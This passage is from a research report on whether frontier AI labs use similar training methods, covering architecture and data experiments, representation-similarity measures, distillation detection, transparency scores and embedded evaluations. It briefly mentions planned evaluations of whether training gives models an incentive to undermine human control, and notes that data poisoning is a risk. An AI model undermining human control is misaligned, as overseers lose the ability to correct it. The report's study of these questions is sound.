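The largest controlled comparison comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, who used more than 6,000 checkpoints, the saved versions of a model at different points in its training. They measured loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct text a higher probability. For each training setup, they plotted loss on ordinary text against loss on the right answers to test questions. The points followed a curve of the form

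L_test ≈ K(L_text − E_text)^κ + E_test

where K and κ are fitted numbers and each E is the lowest loss the setup could reach. If changing a factor only makes a model better or worse overall, its points move along the same curve. If the factor changes what the model gets out of a given level of skill, the whole curve moves.

Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a lot. Switching from Llama, a transformer, to Mamba, a state space model, barely moved it. Changing the model's size, the length of text it could handle or most optimiser settings also had little effect. The table gives the average loss on five tests for models of about 420 million parameters, after each had processed about 8 billion tokens.

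| Pretraining data | Mamba | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted material | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 (general web pages) | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Changing the data makes a difference of up to 0.87, while changing the architecture makes a difference of at most 0.16. However, much of the data effect comes from MMLU, a test of exam-style questions. Without MMLU, data still matters more, but by a much smaller margin. The range across datasets falls to 0.44 for Mamba and 0.25 for Llama, while the largest gap between the architectures is 0.17.

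Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that different architectures may learn very similar things from the same data, but they leave open whether the models also behave alike. Average loss can't show whether they do, because two models with the same average can fail on different questions. The error studies' comparison of two Falcon3 models suggests that architecture affects which mistakes a model makes.

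In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained models of three architectures (a transformer, Mamba and RWKV-4, a modern recurrent network) on the same text in the same order, with six seeds each. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, any two of these models gave words in new sentences probabilities that had a correlation of at least 0.93, even across architectures.

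That is weaker evidence that architecture hardly matters than it seems, because by step 80 the models had seen only about 2% of their training text and had learned little beyond which words are common. Michaelov and colleagues found that word frequency, short word sequences and similarity in meaning to the context together explain up to 98% of the variation in the models' predictions. If these simple patterns explained 93% of the variation in two models' predictions in the same way, the predictions would have a correlation of 0.93 even if everything else the models had learned was unrelated. A better test would remove the effect of these patterns before comparing the models.

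The training objective also affects how similar models become. In *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of small models on data with a controlled overlap. The more training examples two models shared, the more similar their internal activations generally were. In another experiment, both models saw the same pictures, but one learned to name the shape in each picture and the other learned to name the digit. The models became more similar as their labels covered more of the same features. Sharing both data and task had the strongest effect.

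Architecture matters more by other measures. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) found that architectural family predicted the similarity between models' middle layers better than company or data origin did. But the two families were models that read text only from left to right and models that read in both directions, a much bigger difference than one would expect between today's leading chatbots. A second measure of similarity gave no clear result.

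Nagaraj (2026), in *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, broke the activations of Mamba and the transformer Pythia into simpler features and found no systematic differences between the two sets. But Mamba used the same neurons for several unrelated formatting quirks, while Pythia handled them separately. This is a preliminary comparison of two models, but it suggests that networks can learn similar features and store them differently.

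### Effects of post-training

The experiments on data and architecture mostly stop at pretraining. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) followed OLMo 3 and another open family, Tülu 3, through post-training. After the first stage, fine-tuning on example answers, each model's responses to the same open-ended request were already very similar to one another. Later stages made them only slightly more similar.

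To test whether fine-tuning creates this sameness, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about 1,000 examples, including metaphors they had chosen. One extra example of a metaphor the model already favoured raised its share to between 48% and 92% of answers, depending on the topic. After one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model still compared time to a river. The model learned implausible metaphors like this only after training on five to seven copies.

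Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reveals and strengthens preferences that the model acquired in pretraining. If so, models from labs with separate post-training teams could still use the same metaphors. But they measured similarity within single models, not between labs, and commercial post-training uses far more than 1,000 examples.

Style seems to depend more on post-training. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared 18 models on 25 properties of their answers. For each property they calculated

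N = (D_random − D_between) / (D_random − D_within)

where D_within is the average distance between one model's answers to the same prompt, D_between is the distance between different models' answers to it, and D_random is the distance between randomly paired answers. N is 1 if two models differ no more than one model differs from itself, and 0 if they differ as much as random pairs.

| Property | N |
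|---|---|
| Overall meaning (embedding similarity) | 0.91 |
| Shared word sequences (BLEU) | 0.34 |
| Use of headings | 0.24 |
| Type of opening | 0.12 |
| Type of closing | 0.10 |

The models expressed similar ideas but worded and presented them differently. In two post-training pipelines that Qiu and colleagues examined stage by stage, each model's own conventions appeared during fine-tuning on example answers. Two labs' models opening and closing their answers in the same unusual way therefore suggests that the labs' post-training examples came from a common source. Similar ideas are weaker evidence of a common source, because they could come from web text.

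The data also give little support to the idea that models are steadily converging. In five open-weight families with releases from 2024 to 2026, the distance between models changed significantly for 21 properties, and it grew for 14 of them.

### Comparing internal activations

Researchers can inspect an open-weight model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model reads a text. Representation similarity is how alike two models' activations are when both receive the same inputs. Most measures check whether inputs that produce similar activations in one model also do so in the other. They don't compare the individual numbers directly, because the 50th number in one model has no connection with the 50th in another.

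The most common measure is centred kernel alignment (CKA). Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, give the linear version as

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of the two networks' activations, with one row per input and the average of each column subtracted. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA ignores rotation and overall size, so doubling every activation in one network has no effect. It is 1 if the two sets of activations are otherwise identical and 0 if they are uncorrelated.

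CKA also gives little weight to features that cause only small variations. Suppose two networks read four sentences, and each represents the topic as +3 or −3. Each also has a second number, +1 or −1, which represents whether the sentence is polite in the first network and whether it is a question in the second. If these three features are uncorrelated across the four sentences, CKA is 1,296/1,312, or 0.99. The networks score as almost identical even though the first has no information about whether a sentence is a question and the second has none about politeness.

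CKA can be high for reasons unrelated to learning. Usama and Chang compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems. Trained models had an average CKA of 0.61 with each other, while untrained models with random parameters scored 0.86. A high score may therefore partly reflect how such networks process any input.

The choice of layer also matters. Average CKA was 0.88 in the layers before a model seemed to have settled on an answer, but 0.27 in later layers. Pairs of models that gave different answers to a problem had a slightly higher CKA (0.95) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.91). Similar activations are therefore weak evidence that two models will answer alike, let alone that their developers trained them the same way.

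### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes that as AI models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if their architectures, data and objectives differ. If the hypothesis is right, similar representations would not be evidence of similar methods, because capable models would become alike whatever methods their developers used.

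Their main evidence came from comparing vision models with language models. They gave a vision model a set of pictures and a language model the captions. For each picture, they found the k other pictures that the vision model represented most similarly, did the same for the captions with the language model, and calculated the share of neighbours that matched. This overlap was higher for more capable language models.

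*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that a network's size can inflate such scores. If two networks produce random noise, with d numbers for each of n inputs, their CKA averages roughly d/(n + d). With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 numbers for each, that is about 0.5, although the networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks also tend to score higher if the researcher compares every layer of one with every layer of the other and reports the best match, because there are more chances of a high score.

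Their correction is to shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the right pictures, repeat the whole analysis many times, and find a threshold τ that only 5% of shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or 0 if the score is below the threshold. A raw CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20.

After this correction, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The overlap was never inflated much, because chance gives a score of only about 1% with 1,024 pairs and k = 10. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which items are close to each other, but not on the overall arrangement. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

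Later studies dispute what is converging. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that the distinction between nearby and distant items is not the important one. They linked all the items in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of connections that joins them all, and counted the links that two models' trees shared. This overlap also grew with capability, though much less when the lengths of the links had to match too. They take this as evidence that models converge on global structure as well.

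Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, found that about 88% of the links the trees shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the trees mostly repeat the neighbour test. They also criticise the size correction. For one family, LLaMA-1, correcting the best match across all layers turned a rising trend in CKA (0.68) into a falling one (−0.85), but the corrected trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers. They therefore regard global convergence as an open question.

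The neighbour overlap also depends on the size of the test set. Shi and colleagues discuss a 2026 study by Koepke and colleagues in which the overlap collapsed with many more pictures. With 1,000 pictures, the ten nearest to a photo of a dog might be other dogs. With a million, they might be dogs of the same breed in the same pose, and two models are less likely to have the same ten. The overlap stayed fairly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of pictures.

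*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that newer models still show the original trend as long as the captions are clean and informative. But a vision model and a language model are much less alike than two models of the same kind.

For comparing AI labs, similarity between language models is more relevant. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) measured how far 16 language models agreed on which sentences are similar. The correlation was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences, but only about 0.10 among close neighbours. Language models can therefore agree roughly about topics while disagreeing about finer distinctions. This is compatible with the work of Gröger and colleagues, who asked whether agreement grows with capability, not how high it is.

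Outsiders can't use any of these measures on the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, because they can't see the models' activations. Even for open-weight models, high similarity wouldn't show which part of the training caused it.

### Distillation

Distillation can make two labs' models look alike even though the labs trained them very differently. Suppose lab A spends months on reinforcement learning, using programs to check its model's answers. Lab B then collects many of those answers and fine-tunes its own model on them. B's model picks up some of the wording and mistakes of A's model, even though B ran no reinforcement learning. The two models may also have different architectures.

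Distillation could greatly increase how often the two models give the same wrong answer. If they would otherwise agree on 40% of the questions that both get wrong, and distillation makes B's model copy A's answer on half of those questions, agreement rises to 70% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4). An outsider who looked only at outputs might conclude that the labs had converged on one method.

In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). An unnamed US official said Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, 2026). Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Chinese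 officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

Even if distillation took place, measuring how much it explains would require training the same model with and without the American outputs and comparing the results. Only the developer can do this. DeepSeek and Moonshot also distil their own specialist models, so the word "distillation" in a technical report doesn't imply that a company used a rival's model.

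There are several ways to look for distillation from a rival:

- **Account records.** The provider can look for customers who send huge numbers of systematic requests. This can show that someone collected answers, but not what they did with them.
- **Style.** A classifier like Sun and colleagues' can test whether a model writes like its suspected teacher, but similar training examples could also explain a match.
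- **Timing.** If a model suddenly becomes more like one rival after that rival's release, and not more like other models, distillation becomes more likely.
- **Random marks.** The provider can plant arbitrary patterns in its model's answers and check whether another model reproduces them.

Random marks are the most convincing of these, because shared web text can't easily explain a match. Suppose a provider picks 1,000 topics and flips a coin for each to decide which of two equally good phrases its model will favour. A model that learned nothing from those answers should match the coin flips about 500 times. If a rival's model matches 560 times, the chance of getting at least that many matches by luck is less than one in 10,000.

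Even then, the rival may have picked up the marks from answers that users posted online. Failing to find the marks wouldn't rule out copying either. Fortier and colleagues' sandwich experiment suggests that a model may not learn an odd phrase from a single example, so marks probably need to be natural phrases or appear many times.

A lab can also make its model more like another by using the other model as a judge, without copying any of its answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of others and found that they gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a more accurate Llama model's. If a lab rewards its model for scoring well with such a judge, the model's answers could drift towards the judge's.

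### What each measurement can rule out

No single measurement in the table can establish that two closed labs use the same method. The most useful results rule out one of the other explanations.

| Measurement | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Shared mistakes, corrected for accuracy and difficulty | That the models agree only because they are right or the questions are hard | Shared data or suppliers, distillation, benchmark tuning, similar methods |
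| Shared mistakes on newly written questions | Leaked test questions | Shared data or suppliers, distillation, similar methods |
| Similar ideas in open-ended answers | That there was only one right answer | Shared web text, post-training examples, distillation |
| Similar style, or closeness in a family tree | Little by itself | Distillation, a common supplier, similar fine-tuning |
| Disclosed designs | The same architecture, if the designs differ | Shared data, distillation, undisclosed training methods |
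| Representation similarity, corrected for size | Chance and the size of the networks | Shared data, similar architecture, general convergence of capable models |
| Random marks that reappear in another model | Coincidence and independent discovery | Whether the lab copied deliberately, and how much it gained |
| Controlled training of open models | Every factor the researchers held fixed | Whether the result applies to much larger, closed models |

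## Estimating what secrecy hides

The frontier labs disclose so little about their flagship models that the public record fits almost any level of methodological diversity. Analysts can still calculate the range of levels that fit the record and consider which way secrecy biases their results. Independent evaluators now work inside some labs and new disclosure laws have passed, but both mostly focus on safety, so they have done little to narrow the range.

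### What the labs disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company discloses the size of its training data. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Training data and computing power were among the most opaque topics.

Many of the indicators cover matters other than methods, such as usage policies. The table shows how many indicators each of seven companies satisfied in four groups related to how they build models. The first five are the ones on Epoch AI's list of top developers.

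| Company and model | Data acquisition (of 12) | Data properties (of 5) | Computing power (of 9) | Model information (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Anthropic, Claude 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Some of these points are less useful than they look. On computing power, Google and xAI scored only for saying who provides their chips, and Meta scored only for that and for disclosing its carbon emissions. Anthropic's one point for model information was for disclosing which other models, if any, it derived Claude 4 from, which is relevant to distillation but not to architecture. Of the five American labs, only Meta described its architecture in detail.

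A company can score zero even if it has revealed something. Google has described Gemini 2.5 as a sparse mixture of experts, but it still scored 0 out of 4 for model information, presumably because the point for basic properties also requires the model's size.

Careless searching is unlikely to explain the zeros. Six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, didn't submit their own reports, so the researchers looked for the information themselves and had an AI agent repeat the search. On average, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company. For each company, at most one of these was among the 34 indicators about the data, computing power and other resources used to build a model.

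Wan and colleagues also counted how often two companies got the same score on an indicator. OpenAI and Anthropic matched on 85 of the 100, but on 52 of those 85 neither had disclosed enough to earn the point, so the matches aren't evidence that they use similar methods.

### How much disclosure has declined

The fall from 58 to 40.69 overstates how much companies changed their behaviour, because only 9 indicators stayed the same between the two editions and 55 were new. The team also made several indicators stricter, according to Stanford CRFM's official page for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

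The list of companies also changed. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined the index in 2025 and averaged only 21.5 points. Wan and colleagues give exact changes for eight companies that were in both editions, and those companies' average fell by less than 6 points.

The frontier labs did worse than that. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6, OpenAI 14 and Meta 29. Some of this was a real loss of information. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but no provider in 2025, and Meta published no technical report for Llama 4.

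Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) correctly dates the decline to 2025. Some web pages, such as Foxxelabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026*, repeat the 2025 edition's figures but present them as a new fall in 2026. No newer edition seems to have come out by early December 2026, so the scores describe models that the labs have since replaced.

### What labs say about withholding information

Anthropic gave the same answer for 27 of the 100 indicators, saying that the information is proprietary and that keeping it private protects the company's competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google acknowledged withholding information on 30 indicators and sometimes gave more specific reasons. It said that describing training data could help people poison it, which means planting harmful material where a lab will collect it. It also said that a rival who knew the amount of computing power,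 the model's size, the architecture and the data could reconstruct Google's approach.

Wan and colleagues suggest that lawsuits give companies another reason not to describe their data. Copyright owners are suing several developers, and Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion.

Published AI research became more open between 2014 and 2024. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check 56,800 papers from five leading conferences. Over that decade, the share of experimental papers that released their code and used openly available data rose from 11% to 64%. Researchers who publish now reveal much more about each experiment, but this doesn't show what labs decide not to publish.

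### Calculating bounds

An analyst who can't see some labs' designs can report the range of results that the missing entries allow. Suppose four of eight labs disclose their attention design, and all four use design A. If the other four also use A, its share is 100% and the effective number of designs is 1. If none of them does, A's share is 50%. The effective number is then highest if each of the four has a design of its own:

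HHI = 0.5² + 4 × 0.125² = 0.3125

The effective number is 1/0.3125, or 3.2, so the true value lies between 1 and 3.2. An analyst who left out the silent labs would report 1, the lowest possible value.

For N labs with equal weights, of which u are silent and nᵢ disclose design i, the bounds are

lowest = N² / [(largest nᵢ + u)² + sum of the other nᵢ²]

highest = N² / (Σ nᵢ² + u)

The table shows how further information would change the bounds in the example.

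| What the analyst knows | Share of A | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Four labs use A, four are silent | 50% to 100% | 1 to 3.2 |
| A fifth lab also discloses that it uses A | 62.5% to 100% | 1 to 2.3 |
| A fifth lab discloses a different design | 50% to 87.5% | 1.3 to 3.2 |
| Four labs are silent, but only three designs exist | 50% to 100% | 1 to 2.7 |

The last row shows that a coarser classification gives narrower bounds. This is partly an illusion, because differences within a category no longer count.

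Weighting labs by computing power can make the bounds much wider. If the four labs that disclose have 20% of the computing power between them, and the four silent labs have 20% each, A's share could be anywhere from 20% to 100%, and the effective number could be from 1 to 5.

The real situation is worse than the example, because only one of Epoch AI's five top developers, Meta, appears to have disclosed the attention design of a recent flagship model. With one design known and four undisclosed, the effective number lies between 1 and 5, the same range as if no lab had disclosed anything.

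Evidence that two labs differ can narrow the range even if neither reveals its design. Epoch AI's timing tests suggest that OpenAI and Anthropic use different kinds of attention. If so, at most four of the five labs can share a design, and the lowest possible effective number of designs rises from 1 to 1.47.

The same approach works for comparing two models on a coding sheet. If the sheet has ten features, both labs disclose six, and the models match on four of those, the usual similarity score is 4/6, or 0.67. Over all ten features, the score could range from 0.4 to 0.8.

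A change in which labs disclose can create a false trend, just as a change in publication policy can. Suppose all eight labs disclose in the first year, when six use design A and two use design B. The effective number of designs is 1.6. In the second year, both B labs and two of the A labs stop disclosing. The visible labs now all use A, so the effective number appears to fall to 1, although no lab has changed its design. Since the frontier labs have become more secretive, anyone who reports convergence from disclosed designs should check that the same labs disclosed in both years.

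Estimating which values within the bounds are most likely requires an assumption about the labs that did not disclose. The simplest is that the four labs that disclosed are a random sample and that, before they disclosed, every possible industry-wide share for A was equally likely. Given that all four use A, the chance that the other four do too is 5/9, or about 56%, so four matching disclosures leave a lot of doubt even under this favourable assumption.

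### Which way secrecy biases the results

Labs that disclose their designs are probably not a random sample, because a lab has a commercial reason to keep an unusual design to itself. Suppose five of eight labs use design A and three use something unusual. If the labs using A disclose 80% of the time and the others 20%, an analyst would see, on average, 4 labs that use A and 0.6 that don't. A's share would appear to be about 87%, when it is actually 62.5%.

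A lab may advertise an unusual design to attract customers, staff or investors, but see no reason to describe a standard one. If 62.5% of labs use design A, and only 40% of them disclose it while all the other labs disclose theirs, A's apparent share is 40%.

Both cases follow the same rule:

apparent odds of A = true odds of A × (disclosure rate of A's users / disclosure rate of the others)

The true odds are 5 to 3. Multiplying them by 4 gives the first result, and multiplying them by 0.4 gives the second. An analyst who knew the two disclosure rates could correct the bias by reversing the calculation, but outsiders don't know those rates.

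Open-weight developers often fit the second pattern. Moonshot, for example, published its unusual form of linear attention nine months before it released a flagship model that used it. Closed labs seem more likely to fit the first, because their main stated reason for secrecy is to protect what gives them an advantage. If so, their disclosures make them look more alike than they are, unless they are all hiding the same improvements.

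Failed research is even harder to see, because labs rarely describe approaches they tried and abandoned. None of the five American labs earned a point on the index for disclosing how it divides computing power among its teams. Each lab's research therefore probably looks narrower from outside than it is. The labs may also differ more from each other than they seem to, if they tried and abandoned different approaches.

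### Evaluators inside the labs

People who work inside a lab can see what it doesn't publish. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

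In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. In its place, METR published a table of what it could and couldn't discuss.

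The assessment doesn't compare Anthropic's training methods with those of other labs, although one result may reflect a difference. METR first estimated from benchmark scores that Anthropic's progress was 1.9 times its earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. As Bot Mutiny explains, one possible reason is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. The other is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, in which case the result would not be evidence about its methods.

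For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic also shared a private version of its risk report and again had the right to redact. METR's staff may well have learned a lot about how Anthropic trains its models, but outsiders can't use that knowledge.

OpenAI started a similar programme in November 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They will study safeguards, monitoring and alignment (whether models behave as their developers intend).

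Apollo Research's project deals more directly with training methods than Transluce's does. The six-week project in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers only OpenAI's internal tests of alignment. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. One of the team's questions is whether training gives models an incentive to undermine human control. To answer it, the team will presumably need to see how OpenAI rewards its models, but the answer needn't describe the method. Apollo Research may also explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work.

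OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) also concludes that it falls short of the promise.

METR has agreements with both labs, so its staff could in principle learn whether the two use the same methods. But neither programme is designed to find this out, and confidentiality rules would probably stop METR from publishing the answer.

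### Disclosure laws

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU to document each model's architecture, training methods and main design choices. Regulators can request these documents, but the public can't. A voluntary code of practice only encourages companies to consider publishing some of the information. Companies must publish a summary of their training data, and penalties for breaking the rules were due to start in August 2026. Wan and colleagues expect this to raise future transparency scores.

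Two US state laws add little because neither requires labs to disclose how they train their models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report safety incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An incident report might mention a training method, but such cases could not support a systematic comparison.

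### Whether the reasons for secrecy are good ones

Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. If the redacted information could do that, Anthropic knows something useful that at least some rivals don't, which would be evidence that their methods differ. But this evidence is weak, because Anthropic can't be sure what its rivals have discovered, and outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material concerns methods.

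Even someone with no stake in Anthropic's profits has reason to oppose publishing more efficient training methods if they think AI is advancing too fast to be safe. But keeping those methods secret also protects Anthropic's commercial position, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic made a particular redaction for safety or commercial reasons.

Wan and colleagues argue that companies can choose how transparent to be. IBM scored 95 out of 100 and earned every point on data and computing power. But IBM probably has less to lose from disclosure than a frontier lab. It estimated that its Granite 3 8B model cost only $10 million in total, so the details it disclosed are unlikely to help OpenAI or Google much.

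A stronger reply to the labs is that measuring diversity takes much less detail than copying a model. A lab could say that most of its model's layers use linear attention without explaining how it made them work. Rivals would still learn that the approach works at the frontier, which could save them some expensive experiments. The labs' concern is therefore reasonable, but it is a better reason to hide the details than the general type of design.

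### A confidential survey

A trusted body could confidentially ask every lab about its methods and publish only combined results. It could use a coding sheet like the one for open-weight models, with extra questions about reinforcement learning, data suppliers and abandoned research. This would cover training methods directly, but no such survey of the frontier labs appears to exist.

The main technical problem is that there are so few labs. If five labs with equal weights take part and the survey reports an effective number of 1.47 attention designs, anyone can work out that four labs share a design and one differs. A result of 1 would reveal even more, because every lab would learn that all its rivals use the same design it does.

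Researchers often protect people's answers to sensitive questions by adding random noise, but that works badly with so few labs. Suppose each lab flips a coin before answering whether it uses a certain method. On heads it tells the truth, and on tails it flips again and lets the second flip decide the answer. The noise averages out over thousands of respondents, but with five labs, the estimated share using the method has a standard error of about 39 percentage points, so the estimate is practically useless.

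A better option would be to publish an average similarity over many features, or to report only whether the effective number is above or below 2. The body would also have to classify the designs itself, since two labs might describe the same method differently or call different methods by the same name.

The EU's AI Office may be best placed to try this because it can already request the relevant documents. METR's staff have deep access, but only at labs that invite them. The Frontier Model Forum includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but xAI wasn't a member when Wan and colleagues compiled the index. Outsiders also might not trust an industry group to survey its own members.

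A survey could also change the labs' behaviour. A lab that learns it is the only one using a design might drop it as a mistake, or keep it as an advantage its rivals have missed.
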